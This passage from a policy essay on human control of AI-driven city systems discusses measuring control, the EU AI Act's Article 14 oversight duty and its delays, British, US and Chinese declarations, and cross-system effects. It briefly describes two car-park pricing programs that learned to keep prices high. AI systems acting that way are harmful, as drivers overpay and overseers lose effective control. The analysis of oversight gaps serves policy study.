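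A commenter on the post replied that planted errors will mostly test for faults that somebody expects. Planted errors also miss the reasons an organisation might not act on a fault its reviewer has found, such as fear of legal liability.

A more direct test follows from Chin and colleagues' definition of control. Two councils might each leave 90 per cent of their traffic decisions to software and each change their goals ten times. If one got what it wanted nine times and the other three times, the first has more control, even though both use AI equally. The comparison is fair only if their goals were equally difficult and would not have been met anyway. The test also cannot show whether the software influenced which goals the councils chose, so it would have to be used alongside the other measures.

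### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias.

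The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026).

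If a city installs high-risk traffic software before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the city and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the law. If the city installed the software in December 2026 and the cost of leaving it grew by 20 per cent a year, as in the invented example of lock-in, that cost would almost double before the law required anyone to be able to oversee the software.

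Whether the city's software counts as high-risk depends on what each part does. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying draft guidelines, treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk because a malfunction could cause accidents or delay ambulances, but not a system that only analyses traffic flow. Under the 2026 regulation, software used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The city's signal control would therefore come under the duty, but its parking prices probably would not.

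Article 14 covers some of the six conditions better than others. It gives overseers the power to stop a system or reverse its output, but not to change its goal. The requirement for a safe stop covers the first few minutes of a fallback, but a city needs one that can last for weeks. Another article of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not cover the cost of leaving a system or measurements from outside it.

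The rule is meant to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise when a system works as intended. An overseer may therefore have to act even if nothing has malfunctioned. But longer journeys, or the slow reorganisation of a city around its software, might not count as such risks.

Telling overseers about automation bias may also do little to reduce it. A 2025 legal paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the Act for focusing on suppliers and paying too little attention to how a system's design and setting cause the bias. It also finds that the duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce. Even if a supplier clearly warned a hospital about the bias, doctors there might still defer to the machine if they had two minutes for each case and faced blame whenever they overruled it.

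### British, American and Chinese declarations

Other governments' proposals and statements about human control have so far been non-binding. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

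Burnham has indicated that such international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Countries might later turn the principles into laws, and a shared commitment could reduce their fear of falling behind if they slow down. Until then, a British company would face no penalty under the compact for running a system that nobody could stop.

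A government might also promise human control without knowing how to provide it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The institute said there was no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems.

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US,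 China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

Even a written promise would be hard to check. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but may have no real influence over it. To tell whether officers really decide, an inspector would need evidence such as how often they reject recommendations, how long they have to consider them and whether they catch planted errors. Neither country is likely to show its rival such records.

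### Effects that arise between systems

A duty to supervise one system covers only some of the effects that arise between systems. In the case of the two car parks whose pricing programs learned to keep prices high, each owner could meet all six conditions and drivers would still pay too much. Each owner could have full authority over the program, accurate accounts and staff who can set prices by hand. The six conditions protect whoever meets them, but they leave out Chin and colleagues' requirement that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.

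Article 14 of the AI Act likewise concerns the overseers of a single system. Article 72 goes a little further by requiring suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plans by September 2027. But the monitoring duty falls on each system's supplier, who may have no access to data from the other systems, and it covers only high-risk systems.

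One of the Commission's own examples shows how much this can leave out. An AI system forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid every 15 minutes, and companies that trade electricity act on the forecasts. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead these companies and so disrupt the power supply, but it does not class the system as high-risk, because the link between the system and the harm is indirect. Environment optimisers often cause harm this way, through other people's reactions to what the system does.

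Barrett and colleagues also left effects between systems out of their analysis, along with the managers and regulators above the immediate supervisor. STPA can include both, but the work grows quickly as systems are added. Five systems form ten pairs that might interact, and 20 systems form 190. Some effects appear only when three or more systems act together, so checking every pair would miss them.

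A council could instead choose a result it cares about, such as how long residents take to get to work, and make one official responsible for it across all the systems. That official would need data from every operator and the power to pause all their systems together, as the exchange did in the Flash Crash. The council could make both a condition of using its roads or its traffic data. This might work for car parks and delivery fleets, but a navigation company that serves the whole world could refuse and keep advising drivers using data from their own phones. The council would then need a national government to impose the condition, and a small country might need its neighbours to do the same.
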